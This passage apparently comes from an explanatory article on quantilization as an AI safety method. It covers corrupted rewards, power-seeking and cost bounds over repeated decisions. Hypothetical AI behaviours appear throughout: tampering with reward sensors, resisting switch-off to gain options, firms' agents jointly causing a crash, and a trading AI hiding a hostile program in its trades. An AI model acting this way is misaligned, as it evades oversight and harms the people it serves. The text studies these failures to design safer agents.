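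If any state could be corrupt in any way, no agent can do well. The robot can't tell whether the wrong reward is the one for the shower or the one for baking a cake. Everitt and colleagues prove that every agent's worst-case regret (how far its true reward falls short of the best possible) is then at least half that of the worst agent. They therefore assume that at most a small share κ (kappa) of the states is corrupt. They also assume that the agent can reach every state and stay in it. Finally, they assume that high rewards are common, with at least half the states having a true reward of 0.5 or more, at least a tenth having 0.9 or more, and so on.

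Their quantilizer visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one with equal chances and stays there. The assumption about rewards means that about 1 − δ of all states or more are on the list, so the chance of picking a corrupt one is at most κ/(1 − δ). In the worst case, a corrupt state has a true reward of 0 and the others have exactly δ, which gives an average true reward of

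δ × (1 − κ/(1 − δ))

This is highest at δ = 1 − √κ, where the average reward is (1 − √κ)² and the regret is at most 1 − (1 − √κ)². If one state in a thousand is corrupt, the agent sets δ to 0.968. It picks a corrupt state at most 3.2 percent of the time, and its regret is at most about 0.06. Under the same assumptions, agents that maximize reward can have regret close to 1, even if they try to allow for corruption.

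In the terms used for the original bound, γ is uniform over states, q is √κ, and the probability of a corrupt state rises from κ to at most κ/q, which is also √κ. Taylor's assumption requires the designer to believe that people rarely do much unmeasured harm, while here the designer has to believe that corrupt states are few. But an agent that can tamper with its own sensor may have a great many ways to do it, and if each leads to a different state, κ may not be small.

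The outcome also depends on which options the agent treats as equally likely. Suppose one of 100 available actions leads to a sound state with a reward just below 1, and the other 99 lead to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. An agent that quantilizes over states chooses each state half the time. An agent that usually maximizes observed reward and occasionally acts at random spends nearly all its time in the corrupt state, because maximizing leads there and so do almost all random actions.

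Everitt and colleagues point out that sampling from the highest-scoring policies can fail in the same way. If many routes lead into and out of a single corrupt state, many different policies will collect its reward and score highly, and choosing among them at random will only vary the route. Their general version avoids this by finding policies that get their rewards from separate groups of states. It picks a state at random from all the groups and follows the policy for that state's group. They present this as a theoretical definition, since the agent would first have to estimate the value of every stationary policy (one whose actions depend only on the current state).

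Turner and Tadepalli's result on power-seeking also uses a uniform base distribution. They illustrate it with a choice in the video game Pac-Man, where the player can die to a nearby ghost, or survive and reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. A 0.5-quantilizer takes the highest-utility outcome two thirds of the time and the next one a third of the time. It is therefore more likely to die than to survive in the two cases where death ranks first, and more likely to survive in the other four.

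In general, if the larger set of outcomes contains n copies of the smaller one, at least n times as many rearrangements of the utilities favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. Here n is 2. In a realistic setting n could be enormous, because an agent that stays switched on or acquires resources can bring about many more outcomes. The result is about most ways of assigning utilities, so it doesn't determine what an agent with one particular score will do.

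The cost bound gives little protection here because a uniform γ already makes power-seeking likely. If 999 out of 1,000 outcomes require the agent to stay switched on, it stays on with probability 0.999 under γ. If γ is instead based on people who would almost never resist being switched off, then however many outcomes the agent could reach after resisting, the bound keeps resistance rare unless q is very small.

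Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that their result also holds for other base distributions γ if every outcome in the larger set is at least as likely under γ as every outcome in the smaller set. A human γ would not meet this condition if each power-seeking outcome were rare under it.

### Repeated decisions

The bound covers one decision. If an agent quantilizes two decisions separately with the same q, it can multiply a cost that depends on both by 1/q². Taylor showed this with the game in which the agent names a number between 0 and 1, played twice with q = 0.125. An agent that quantilizes each game separately picks both numbers from the range 0.875 to 1. An agent that treats the two games as one decision picks from the top eighth of all pairs, those that add up to at least 1.5.

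Suppose only pairs in which both numbers are at least 0.875 have any cost. Two random numbers form such a pair one time in 64, but the agent that plays separately forms one every time.

| Method | Expected total utility | Cost compared with γ |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate in both games | 1 | 1 |
| Quantilize the pair | 1.67 | 8 |
| Quantilize each game | 1.88 | 64 |

The same thing can happen when several agents act at once. Suppose the market crashes only if ten trading firms all sell on the same morning, and each firm's staff would independently sell one morning in ten, so the chance of a crash is one in ten billion. If each firm replaces its staff with a 0.1-quantilizer, and selling has the highest score at every firm that morning, they all sell. Each agent has multiplied its firm's chance of selling by 10, which is within its limit, but the crash is now certain. Real traders often react to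 the same news, so the original chance would be higher than one in ten billion, but the agents would still increase it.

With T separate decisions, the overall cost factor can be as high as (1/q)ᵀ. To keep that factor at 100 over 1,000 decisions, the agent would need a q of about 0.995 for each decision. It could then discard only the worst half a percent of its options each time.

The agent could instead quantilize its whole plan as a single action, which keeps the overall factor at 1/q but leaves much less selection for each decision. Suppose a plan consists of 100 independent decisions, each with normally distributed scores. Quantilizing the whole plan at q = 0.01 raises the average score by only 0.27 standard deviations per decision, compared with 2.67 if the agent quantilizes each decision separately at the same q. However, the overall factor can reach 100¹⁰⁰ when the decisions are quantilized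 separately.

Taylor considered a fix for the case where the total cost is the sum of the costs of each decision. The bound then applies to each decision, and adding the results shows that the total expected cost is at most 1/q times the total under γ. This holds for any number of separate decisions. Assuming that costs add up may be reasonable for a delivery agent whose mistakes each delay a single parcel, but not for the ten firms, because the damage comes from their selling together.

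Her own counterexample is a stock-trading AI that buys or sells one share of Google every minute. Another computer records each sale as a 1 and each purchase as a 0, and after a million minutes it runs the resulting file as a program. The AI could choose its trades to spell out the code of a hostile AI. People buy or sell with equal probability, so each trade has a probability of one half under γ. A designer who assumed that costs add up across trades would conclude that this AI is at most twice as costly as random trading. But random trading would produce that exact sequence with a probability of only 1 in 2 to the power of a million.

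Taylor noted that an agent that quantilized each trade separately would not write the hidden program. But she argued that the assumption of additive costs does not rule the program out, so that assumption alone can't show that an agent is safe. She thought separate quantilization was usually not dangerous, and asked for an assumption that would permit it and exclude the program. The new assumption would have to be stricter than additive costs but looser than the original constraint, which treats all the decisions as one.

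Vanessa Kosoy extended quantilization to Markov decision processes, the standard model of an agent acting over many steps. The agent is in one of a finite number of states, and its action determines the probabilities of the next state. In her version, each state has a known reward and an unknown, non-negative penalty. A reference policy, such as ordinary human behaviour, replaces γ, and the designer assumes that the policy's average penalty is at most η.

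Let Z_P(s) be the share of time that the agent spends in state s, with later times counting for less if the designer discounts the future, and let Z_ref(s) be the same share for the reference policy. The adversary does best by putting the whole penalty on the state where the ratio of these shares is highest. The guaranteed value is therefore

average reward − η × max Z_P(s)/Z_ref(s)

If people spend 0.1 percent of their time in some state and the agent spends 5 percent there, the ratio is 50. With η = 0.01, the agent's guaranteed value is at least 0.5 below its average reward.

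The best policy is no longer simply a draw from the top fraction q, because the agent can't freely choose how much time it spends in each state. It may have to pass through one state to reach another. The agent can still ignore how it reached its current state, but it may need to take into account how much time has passed. Even that is unnecessary with the usual geometric discounting, where each step counts for a fixed fraction of the one before. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, the best policy here may have to be random, and it depends on where the agent starts. Kosoy also gave an algorithm that finds it in time polynomial in the size of the problem, so this is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization.

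Her extension allows for some of the interactions between decisions that the additive repair misses, because one action can affect which states the agent reaches later. If the state in Taylor's trading example includes the file's contents, people almost never reach the state in which the file contains a hostile program, so an agent that reached it reliably would have an enormous ratio and therefore a very poor guarantee. But a million-bit file has 2 to the power of a million possible contents, too many states for any algorithm to list. If the designer leaves the file out of the state, the penalty can't depend on it and the guarantee doesn't cover what the program does.
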